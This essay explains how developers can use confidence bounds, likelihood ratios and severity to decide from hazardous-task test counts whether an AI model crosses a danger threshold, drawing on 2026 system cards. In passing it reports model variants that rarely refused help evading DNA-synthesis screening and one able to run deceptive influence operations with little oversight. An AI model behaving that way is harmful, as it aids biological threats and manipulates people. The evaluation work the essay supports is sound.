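# Likelihood ratios and confidence intervals in pass/fail decisions on dangerous AI capabilities

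## Hazardous-task tests and the decisions they inform

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as planning how to obtain a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations run some of them. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model as planned. Language models produce their output partly at random, so a model may complete a task on one try and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run many tries and count the successes.

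Statisticians disagree about what one can conclude from such a count. One school considers how often a decision procedure would go wrong over many repeated tests, and reports a confidence bound. Another, following the biostatistician Richard Royall, reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one stated rate over another. Both use the same count and probability model.

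### Attempts, successes and the true rate

An attempt is one scored try by the model at a hazardous task. A success is an attempt in which the model completes the task, so in this field a success is the bad outcome. Neither word means much until the tester fixes the conditions. In its system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a test in September 2026 that had the model design RNA sequences. For each attempt, the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The same model might well have done better with a larger allowance.

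Safeguards matter at least as much, because a refusal counts as a failed attempt and hides any ability the model has. Anthropic had this problem on several biology tests and took those scores from an earlier version of the model without harmlessness safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a related problem with an OpenAI model. An early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A rate therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, and a developer who quotes it without the configuration gives an incomplete result.

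Whether an attempt counts as a success depends on the grader. In Anthropic's version of the DNA-screening test, a design had to meet five criteria to count as a success. The company warns that the automatic scoring may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that would not yield a functioning virus.

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 200 attempts and counts 4 successes, a measured rate of 2%. The developer has also set a danger threshold of 5%, meaning it considers the model too dangerous to deploy as planned if the success rate is 5% or higher. Two hundred attempts is a lot by current standards. In the RNA test, each model had eight.

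The measured rate is an estimate of the true rate, *p*, which nobody observes directly. The true rate is the proportion of attempts that would succeed if the tester continued indefinitely under the same conditions. The measured rate can differ from it by chance. If the true rate is exactly 2%, a test of 200 attempts will produce 4 successes on average, but about 96% of such tests will produce anything from 1 to 8, giving measured rates from 0.5% to 4%.

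The standard description of this variation is the binomial model. With *n* attempts and a true rate *p*, the probability of exactly *x* successes is

P(x successes) = C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The factor pˣ is the probability that *x* particular attempts succeed, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ is the probability that all the others fail. C(n, x) counts the ways of choosing which attempts succeed, which is 64,684,950 for 4 successes in 200 attempts. At a true rate of 2%, the formula gives 64,684,950 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98¹⁹⁶, or about 0.197, so even a model with that rate produces exactly 4 successes in only about one test out of five.

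The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of success on another, and that every attempt has the same probability of success. Real tests fit both assumptions poorly, since attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and tasks differ in difficulty. If the 200 attempts consisted of ten tries at each of twenty tasks, the model could average 2% by completing one task 40% of the time and the other nineteen never, so the average would be of little use to a developer worried about that one task.

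### Two errors, two kinds of hypothesis

A developer deciding from such a count can make two errors. A wrongful pass clears a model whose true rate is at or above the danger threshold, and a wrongful fail holds back a model whose true rate is below it. The most obvious rule, passing the model whenever its measured rate is below 5%, can easily produce a wrongful pass. In the example, this rule allows up to nine successes, and a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce nine or fewer in about 45% of tests.

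A rule that allows no successes has the opposite fault. It would almost never clear a model with a true rate of 5%, but it would hold back a model with a true rate of 2% in about 98 tests out of 100. Four successes in 200 would fail this rule but pass the more lenient one, so the decision in this example is open to argument.

To do better, the developer has to state which hypotheses it is comparing. A simple hypothesis specifies one value, such as a true rate of 2%, while a composite hypothesis specifies a range, such as a true rate below 5%. The difference matters because the binomial formula needs a single value of *p* to give a probability. The developer wants to know whether the true rate is below 5% or at least 5%, and both of those hypotheses are composite.

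The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the observed data. It is calculated with the binomial formula, but now the data stay fixed, at 4 successes in 200, while the hypothesis varies. The likelihood of a 2% rate is 0.197, as above, and that of a 5% rate is 0.0174. The second figure means that a model with a 5% rate would produce exactly 4 successes in 1.74% of tests, not that there is a 1.74% chance that the true rate is 5%. Likelihoods for different rates need not add up to one, and a single likelihood is of very little use to a developer until it is compared with others.

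The hypothesis "below 5%" is composite: it covers many possible rates, so it has no single likelihood. The data have a probability of 0.090 if the rate is 1%, 0.197 if it is 2% and 0.055 if it is 4%. A likelihood ratio compares two simple hypotheses, each specifying one rate, so someone has to choose which safe rate to compare with the threshold. A confidence bound does not require this choice because it covers the whole range with one limit.

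### How developers decide in 2026

Few published decisions are as neat as the example. Anthropic defines its main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in words, without a success rate. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known kinds of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on novel weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

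One level down, Anthropic sets a numerical threshold for each automated test and treats reaching it as notable. The table gives the main thresholds from the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without extra safeguards.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Notable if | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
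| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Score at or above the expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | CB-1 | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | One pathogen of ten |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | CB-2 | Mean above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above it on both |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Mean above that of a standard protein model | Above it |

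Most of these tests return a graded score, so the binomial model does not apply to them directly, but chance poses the same problem. The cut-offs are fixed numbers for a score, a mean or a count, and none allows for chance. On the first virology task, the margin was 0.01. Confidence bounds and likelihood ratios are meant to address whether a second run would have landed on the same side of the cut-off.

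The verdicts did not follow mechanically from the table. On CB-1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. As a precaution, it treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did, even though the DNA-screening result fell well short of its cut-off. On CB-2, the model exceeded the cut-offs shown, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold because experts who had worked with it reported weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic describes the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of this class.

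That pattern has held across several releases. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. An argument from remaining weaknesses may be sound, but it has no stated error rate, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much improvement would overturn it.

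To reach Anthropic's second tier for influence campaigns, a model must be able to run deceptive operations from end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships and manipulate its targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run the operations. But the test had saturated, meaning that scores had reached its ceiling, and the model's effect on real people remained unknown. Anthropic declined to conclude that the model had "conclusively surpassed" the tier. In the same document, Anthropic responded to an unresolved question about biology by assuming that the model was over the line. A pass/fail rule has to specify in advance which conclusion stands when the evidence is inconclusive.

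The successor models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models do not reach CB-2 but complains that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have triggered it. The card reports that in an exercise with biologists, no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. The card gives no pass/fail threshold for either figure.

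Even a numerical criterion can leave room for dispute. Anthropic said it decided that Mythos 5.1 could not dramatically accelerate research partly because it saw no sustained doubling of the pace of its own AI progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reports that by November the nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to the company's decision that the 5.2 models remain below the threshold for automated research. The best estimate is just under two, but the plausible range extends well above it, so readers who consider only the estimate will reach a different verdict from those who consider the range.

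OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High and Critical capability from "additional informational assessments". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both models in the release, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Some of the biology tests are exploratory. In one, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. OpenAI uses this test to explore whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test, and a pass mark would make little sense for that purpose.

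A single success rate is usually one input among several. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and on what it knew of earlier models. It ran only a few tests of its own, to complement the rest. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought full automation of AI research unlikely, a judgment it could not have reached from any single test.

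Tests can also fail to provide the input a decision needs. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the earlier Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks could not provide one. METR would have needed more hard tasks. A decision rule for 4 successes in 200 attempts assumes that the tasks are already hard and relevant enough for a low success rate to be reassuring.

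The final decision also has more than two possible outcomes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one model in two forms: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for access. In a release like this, a failed test on a hazardous biology task may only determine which customers get the model without the strong safeguards, rather than keep it off the market.

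## Confidence bounds and the error rates behind them

An upper confidence bound is the highest true rate that is still plausible given the observed count. To find it, the developer raises the assumed rate until the probability of a count that low or lower falls to a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is usually 5%, which gives a 95% bound.

### Building the exact bound

If the true rate is 3%, the binomial formula gives a probability of 0.281 for four or fewer successes in 200 attempts. A model with that rate would therefore produce a count this low in more than a quarter of tests, so 3% is still quite believable, though higher rates soon become less so.

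| True rate | Probability of four or fewer successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.948 |
| 2% | 0.629 |
| 3% | 0.281 |
| 4% | 0.095 |
| 4.5% | 0.051 |
| 5% | 0.026 |

The probability reaches 0.05 at a rate of about 4.52%. That rate is the 95% upper confidence bound for 4 successes in 200, and because it lies below the danger threshold of 5%, the model passes. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two authors who published the method in 1934. For *x* successes in *n* attempts, it is the rate *p* at which

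P(0 successes) + P(1 success) + … + P(x successes) = 0.05

where each term comes from the binomial formula. They also call the bound "exact", because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves and no approximation to them. The number of attempts matters as much as the measured rate. One success in 50 attempts is also 2%, but the bound is then 9.1% and the model fails.

The sum includes counts below four because a developer who would pass a model with four successes would also pass it with fewer. To calculate the rule's error rate, the developer needs the probability of every result that leads to a pass.

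The developer can reach the same verdict without calculating the bound. It assumes that the true rate is exactly 5%, calculates the probability of four or fewer successes, and rejects that assumption if the probability is below 0.05. Here the probability is 0.026, so the developer rejects a rate of 5%. It can also reject every higher rate, because four or fewer successes become less likely as the rate rises. A calculation at 5% is therefore enough to test the whole composite hypothesis "5% or higher". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that in general a test rejects a value exactly when the matching confidence interval excludes it. Requiring an upper bound below 5% is thus equivalent to requiring a tail probability below 0.05.

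With 200 attempts, a model passes if it succeeds four times or fewer. Five successes would give an upper confidence bound of 5.2%, above the 5% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% therefore passes wrongly in 2.6% of tests, and a more dangerous model does so less often. The developer was willing to accept an error rate of 5%, but allowing a fifth success would raise it to 6.2%, and the limit has to be a whole number.

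The example is close enough to the threshold that the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval changes the verdict. Much statistical software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which divides the 5% error equally between a lower and an upper limit. Its upper limit is the success rate at which four or fewer successes have a probability of 2.5%. That rate is 5.04%, so the model fails. The one-sided bound suits this decision better, because half of the two-sided interval's error allowance covers the risk of setting the lower limit too high, which is irrelevant to whether the model is safe enough. But the developer has to choose before it sees the count. If it picks whichever interval gives the answer it wants, neither interval's error rate applies to its decision procedure.

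*SafeStart* (2026) is a study of safety in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their component networks for each token. Operators can save computing power by using even fewer, but this reduces safety. The researchers counted their remedy for this as no worse than the original model if the upper limit of a 90% interval for the change was below 3 percentage points. A two-sided 90% interval leaves 5% above its upper limit, so this is the one-sided 95% rule. For their wider set of comparisons, they set the margin only after running two models. They disclosed this and gave separate results for the five models they ran afterwards, for which the usual error rates are easier to defend.

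### What the 95% describes

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated tests. If a developer repeatedly tested the same model, with 200 fresh attempts each time, the count and the bound would vary from test to test, but the true rate would not change. At least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. Statisticians call this proportion the coverage. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the bound falls below the true rate only when the count is four or fewer, so the coverage is 97.4%.

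The share of passed models that are dangerous depends on how many dangerous models enter testing, which the confidence bound doesn't measure. A bound of 4.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer's models all had a true rate of exactly 5%, only 2.6% of them would pass, as the theory predicts, but every one of those passes would be wrongful. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly mistake confidence intervals for Bayesian credible intervals. A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but to compute one, the analyst must first specify how probable the various rates were before the test.

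Despite this limitation, the guarantee holds for any true rate, provided the attempts fit the binomial model, so nobody has to agree beforehand on how dangerous the AI model probably is. A regulator who distrusts a developer's opinion of its own model can still accept the error rate.

### Why approximate bounds fail near zero

Published evaluations often use a simpler formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval. It takes the measured rate, written p̂, and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

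upper bound = p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The justification is the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). Under this theorem, an average over many independent attempts follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. About 5% of that distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre.

For 4 successes in 200, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.6%, well below the exact 4.5%. The formula uses the measured rate both as the estimate and to calculate the standard error. When a model happens to produce a low count, the estimate is therefore too low, and the standard error understates how far off it might be. With no successes, the standard error and the bound are both zero, as if the test had proved the capability absent.

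In the running example, six successes give a Wald bound of 4.98%, so a developer relying on the formula would pass the model on any count up to six. A model with a true success rate of 5% produces six or fewer successes in 12.4% of tests, so the wrongful-pass rate would be more than twice the 5% maximum the developer believed it to be.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all the rates, most of them far from zero, but tests for dangerous capabilities tend to involve rates near zero, where the Wald formula does worst.

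The Wald interval can be unreliable even with a large sample. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% by 953 attempts and falls to 85.2% at 954. These jumps occur because counts are whole numbers. Near zero, the binomial distribution is also skewed, with a long tail of high counts. Brown and colleagues add that this skewness can matter more than the jumps for one-sided intervals, such as an upper bound.

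Statisticians disagree about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error at each candidate rate rather than at the measured rate. They consider the exact interval too wide. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that much of the methodological literature agrees, but that practitioners still use exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

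Whether the exact or the approximate method is better depends on the consequences of an error. Someone comparing two chatbots' scores has little reason to prefer an interval that is too wide over one that is slightly too narrow. With a danger threshold, an exact bound that is too wide wrongly fails some additional models, while an approximate bound that is too narrow passes dangerous models more often than the developer has agreed to accept. The exact method is the safer default, and a computer finds the bound instantly. The choice doesn't change the result in the running example, where the Wilson bound is 4.4% and five successes would take it just over the threshold.

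### Who has to prove what

So far the developer has assumed that the model is dangerous until the test shows otherwise. It could instead assume that the model is safe and hold it back only if the test shows that the rate is too high. It would then fail the model if the lower confidence bound were above the threshold. This bound is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 5% probability.

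The two rules give different results for a model with 6 successes in 200 trials. The upper bound is 5.8%, so the developer has not shown that the rate is below 5%, and the model fails under the upper-bound rule. It passes under the lower-bound rule because the lower bound is 1.3%, which does not show that the rate is above 5%. The rules disagree for every count from 5 to 15. A developer using the lower-bound rule would not hold the model back until it reached 16 successes, a measured rate of 8%.

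Both rules have a 5% error rate, but the upper-bound rule limits wrongful passes and the lower-bound rule limits wrongful fails. Under the lower-bound rule, a model with a true rate of 8% would pass about 46% of the time.

The rules also give developers opposite incentives, because a small test produces a high upper bound and a low lower bound. A developer that must get the upper bound below 5% needs at least 59 attempts to have any chance of passing, and benefits from running more. If the developer only has to keep the lower bound at or below 5%, it does best by testing as little as possible. With eight attempts, the number Anthropic gave each model in its RNA test, a model could complete the hazardous task twice and still pass.

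Environmental regulators have long used both rules. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Unified Guidance* (2009) for groundwater, officials presume that a site meets the pollution standard unless the lower confidence limit for the concentration exceeds it. Once a site is under clean-up, they presume that it fails the standard until the upper confidence limit falls below it. If the interval straddles the standard, the presumption stands. EPA warns that an interval from only a few samples may be wide enough for this to happen even when the true concentration is on one side of the standard.

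When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, at the time required stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. The relevant capability was helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had ruled out the need for the stricter protections with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. It therefore released Opus 4 with the protections in place and kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring.

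That decision did not use a confidence bound, and the policy did not specify a numerical margin below the threshold. It still followed the logic of the upper-bound rule, because an inconclusive result led to the cautious outcome. The rule was easier to apply because the cautious outcome was a release with more safeguards. A developer that must either pass a model or shelve it will feel more pressure to read an inconclusive result as a pass.

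The burden can grow as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. The company committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

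### Power

The upper-bound rule limits wrongful passes at the planning stage, whatever the size of the test, but it does not do the same for wrongful fails. A test's power is the probability that it will clear a model that really is below the threshold. The table near the start of this discussion gives the power of the 200-attempt test. A model with a true rate of 1% passes 95% of the time. At 2%, a model passes about 63% of the time, so the developer would wrongly hold it back in more than a third of tests. At 4%, which is still below the threshold, a model passes less than 10% of the time.

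Increasing the number of attempts to 400 raises the chance that a model with a true rate of 2% passes from 63% to 94%. The rule then allows 12 successes, and a model at the threshold still wrongly passes less than 4% of the time.

None of these figures can be calculated until someone names a safe rate. A developer cannot simply ask for "90% power", because power ranges from almost nothing for a model whose true rate is just below the threshold to nearly 100% for one whose rate is close to zero. It has to say which models it particularly wants to clear. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they decide how many patients a trial needs. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, distinguishes the difference between treatments that "we should be happy to find" from a larger one that "we should not like to miss". Statisticians plan a trial's power around the larger difference. The equivalent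 for a hazardous-task test is a rate low enough that the developer would be sorry to hold the model back.

A confidence bound therefore involves a specific alternative only while the developer is designing the test. Four successes in 200 attempts give the same bound and verdict whether the designers chose 1% or 3% as the safe alternative. A likelihood ratio, however, is calculated using the safe alternative, so the result depends on which rate they chose.

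*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this reasoning to published evaluations. They argue that testers can readily show that a model can do something, but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. They treat absence as a claim that testers must prove, using a one-sided test like the one above to show that the true rate lies below a stated threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves for this claim, along with a sequential version that can reduce the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is absent. They found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

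If a small test pushes the exact upper bound below the threshold, the limit on wrongful passes still holds despite the test's low power, and the developer was lucky to get a conclusive result. Low power causes harm when testers see few or no successes and report the capability as absent without checking whether a dangerous model could easily have produced the same count. For example, a model with a true success rate of 5% would have at most one success in 50 attempts in 28% of tests. The finding by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi is mainly a reason to treat such reports as inconclusive, and it does not show that the models were dangerous.

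### Several capabilities at once

A developer usually tests for more than one hazard, and each test adds another chance of error. Suppose it tests five capabilities with 200 attempts each, and the true rate is exactly 5% for all of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful pass is about 12.5%, compared with 2.6% for a single test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance by the number of capabilities, so with five of them each test gets 1% instead of 5%. The developer can then accept only three successes in 200, and a capability with a true rate of 2% passes 43% of the time instead of 63%. Simes's method is less strict. It ranks the tail probabilities and compares the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. In its basic form, however, it tests only the hypothesis that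 every capability is at or above its threshold. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least one capability is below its threshold, which is of limited use to a developer who needs to know whether the other four are too.

*SafeStart* uses Holm's method for some of its comparisons, which gives a separate result for each hypothesis. The method applies Bonferroni's limit to the smallest p-value, then relaxes the limit for each larger one in turn, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

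Whether the developer needs a correction depends on how it will use the results. If it plans to publish five separate claims of absence, or to remove a different safeguard for each capability that passes, a single false claim can do harm and a correction is sensible. If it will release the model only when all five tests pass, it needs no correction to control wrongful passes, because a model with even one capability at the threshold would pass that capability's test at most 2.6% of the time. Requiring five passes does make wrongful fails far more common, and a correction would add to them. A model with a true rate of 2% on all five capabilities would pass every test less than 10% of the time, and only about 1.5% of the time with Bonferroni's correction.

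### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks a long-run error rate is relevant to judging a single case, even though it can seem irrelevant to someone deciding about one model. On her account, data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter of a book on statistical inference, uses a medical example from Royall. A new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, and doctors believe the old treatment's success rate was about 20%. If the new treatment were no better, the probability of fewer than 9 successes would be about 0.997. The claim that the new rate exceeds 20% has therefore passed a severe test. The claim that it exceeds 90% has not, because 9 out of 17 is far below what a 90% rate would produce.

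The same reasoning applies to 4 successes in 200. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of five or more successes would be 0.974, so "below 5%" has passed a fairly severe test. The corresponding probability is 0.905 for "below 4%", 0.719 for "below 3%" and only 0.371 for "below 2%". A developer who reports the whole series, rather than only a verdict, shows readers how quickly the support weakens as the claimed bound gets lower.

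Severity also depends on the number of successes the developer observed. With two successes instead of four, the severity of "below 5%" would be 0.998, although the rule and its 2.6% rate of wrongful passes at the threshold would be the same. With six successes, the model would fail under the upper-bound rule, yet "below 5%" would still have a severity of 0.876, and "above 5%" would have a severity of only 0.062. Such a fail means that the developer has not shown that the success rate is below 5%, but it is very poor evidence that the model is dangerous.

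The 0.974 is just one minus the ordinary test's 0.026, so a sceptic could fairly say that Mayo has renamed a tail probability. She does add a reason to care about that probability in a single case, and she requires the analyst to check first the model's assumptions and whether anyone selected the result after seeing the data. Royall's objection is more basic. Both the error rate and the severity include the probabilities of counts that the developer never observed, and he denies that those probabilities have any bearing on the evidence from four successes.

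## The Law of Likelihood and Royall's measure of evidence

Royall measures evidence with a rule that uses only the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis. The philosopher Ian Hacking named it the Law of Likelihood in 1965, and Royall built his book *Statistical Evidence* (1997) on it. Under the law, an observation x is evidence supporting hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if P(x | A), the probability of x if A is true, is greater than P(x | B), the probability of x if B is true. The likelihood ratio P(x | A)/P(x | B) measures the strength of that evidence.

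Royall's example is a diagnostic test that is positive for 95% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result supports "disease" over "no disease" with a ratio of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. A negative result supports "no disease" over "disease" with a ratio of 0.98/0.05, or 19.6.

### Evidence, belief and action

Even with a likelihood ratio of 47.5, a patient who tests positive can still be unlikely to have the disease if it is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has it. Among 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 with the disease will test positive, and so will 1,998 of the 99,900 without it. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 4.5% chance of having the disease.

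A doctor might say that a patient probably doesn't have a disease, that the patient should take the treatment anyway because it is harmless and the disease is harmful, and that the test result is strong evidence that the patient has the disease. Royall thinks the doctor can consistently say all of this, because the statements answer three different questions: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the result as evidence about one hypothesis against another. The first answer depends partly on how common the disease is, and the second also depends on the consequences of treating and not treating. Royall offers the law as an answer only to the third question, which in his view depends only on the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

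People easily confuse these questions. In a passage that Mayo quotes in her blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, Royall imagines someone who sees that the probability of disease is still low after the test and takes the positive result as evidence that the patient is healthy. He calls this "simply and unequivocally wrong". The result raised the probability of disease from 0.1% to 4.5%, so it can't be evidence that the patient is healthy.

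For the developer with 4 successes in 200 attempts, the question about evidence is whether this count favours a true rate of 2% over one of 5%, and by how much. Whether the model is probably safe and whether to release it also depend on prior odds and the costs of the two errors.

Mayo objects that a comparison of this kind isn't very useful, because knowing that one hypothesis has a lower likelihood than another doesn't tell her whether she has good evidence for or against either. Royall accepts this restriction as correct, since he holds that observations can't validly be interpreted as evidence about a single hypothesis. *Likelihoods*, a chapter of an online textbook by the psychologist Daniel Lakens, gives an odd-looking example. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, the data favour a 30% chance of heads over an 80% chance by a factor of 803,462. Nobody should conclude that the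 chance is 30%, because 50% explains the flips far better than either.

The restriction also limits what a developer can check. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* points out that checking a statistical model means asking whether that one model is adequate, and that the law cannot be used to assess a single hypothesis on its own. A developer who suspects that its 200 attempts were not independent needs a method other than the likelihood ratio to find out.

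### Why accept the law

One of Royall's arguments starts from deduction. If a hypothesis implies that something cannot happen, and it happens, the hypothesis is false. For example, a single success disproves a developer's claim that a model can never complete a task. A claim about a rate rules out far less, since a model with a true success rate of 5% could in principle succeed on none of its 200 attempts or on all of them. The law of likelihood extends the deductive rule to such cases by making support a matter of degree. The hypothesis that made the result less probable loses support relative to its rival, and if it made the result impossible, the likelihood ratio against it is infinite.

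The extension works only for comparing hypotheses. In a test with many thousands of attempts, any exact number of successes is improbable whatever the true success rate, so a low probability cannot by itself be a reason to reject a hypothesis.

Royall also argues that the law agrees with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information. For two hypotheses, the theorem gives

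odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

In the medical example, the odds of disease start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 47.5 gives 47.5 to 999, which is the 4.5% probability above. Two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is will end up with different odds, but the test result multiplies both by the same factor. Royall therefore thinks a Bayesian who rejects the law undermines his own position. Royall values the ratio partly because it needs no prior probabilities, so he is not arguing for Bayesian statistics. The argument has little force against Mayo, who doesn't accept that a measure of evidence should have the form Bayes's theorem gives it.

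Strong evidence can favour the wrong hypothesis. A model with a true success rate of 5% may, by chance, produce so few successes that the count strongly favours 2% over 5%. Royall calls this misleading evidence and shows that it can't happen often.

### The bound on misleading evidence

Suppose B is true, and let *k* be any number greater than 1. Let S be the set of all results that would favour A over B by a ratio of at least *k*. For every result x in S,

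P(x | A) ≥ k × P(x | B), so P(x | B) ≤ P(x | A)/k

Adding this up over all the results in S gives

P(S | B) ≤ P(S | A)/k ≤ 1/k

The last step holds because P(S | A) is a probability and cannot exceed one. So if B is true, the chance of a ratio of at least 8 in favour of A is at most 1/8, and the chance of a ratio of at least 32 is at most 1/32. The proof needs only two simple hypotheses and correct probabilities for the results under each, so it doesn't depend on the binomial formula or any other particular model.

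The bound also requires the developer to choose A before seeing the data. Someone who sees the count first and then picks the hypothesis that fits it best can get a large ratio almost whenever they want. The bound applies to a test with a fixed number of attempts, and a version of it still holds when the tester keeps adding attempts.

In many problems the true probability is much lower than 1/*k*. Royall worked it out for measurements that follow a normal distribution with a known spread, where the two hypotheses specify different means. *Pure Likelihood Methods*, a chapter of a 2014 textbook by Charles Rohde, gives the result as

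Φ(−c√n/2 − ln(k)/(c√n))

Here *c* is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, *n* is the number of measurements, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Royall called this the bump function. If the means are very close together or the measurements very few, *c*√*n* is small and the second term is large, so the data barely distinguish the hypotheses and almost never produce a ratio as large as *k* in either direction. If the means are far apart or the measurements many, the first term is large and the data nearly always favour the true hypothesis. The probability of misleading evidence therefore peaks in between, where *c*√*n* equals √(2 ln *k*). At the peak it is about 0.021 for a ratio of 8 and 0.004 for a ratio of 32, compared with the general bounds of 0.125 and 0.031.

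### What a ratio of 8 or 32 means

Royall uses two urns to show how strong the evidence is at a given likelihood ratio. One contains only white balls, and the other contains half white and half black. Someone picks an urn without revealing which, then draws balls one at a time, putting each back and mixing before the next draw. A white ball has probability 1 if the urn is all white and 1/2 if it is mixed, so each consecutive white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three white balls give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and five give 32.

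Royall takes these two values as his benchmarks. *Likelihoods* calls a ratio of 8 moderately strong evidence and one of 32 strong. A ratio between 1/8 and 8 is weak evidence, whichever hypothesis it favors. The benchmarks are conventions, like the 95% in a confidence bound, but a reader new to likelihood ratios can at least interpret a ratio of 8 by asking how convincing three white balls in a row would be.

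Evidence from independent sets of data can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the ratios compare the same two hypotheses. A developer who obtained a ratio of 11 in one test and 11 again in a fresh test of the same model would have a combined ratio of 121, the same as if it had pooled all the attempts and calculated the ratio once.

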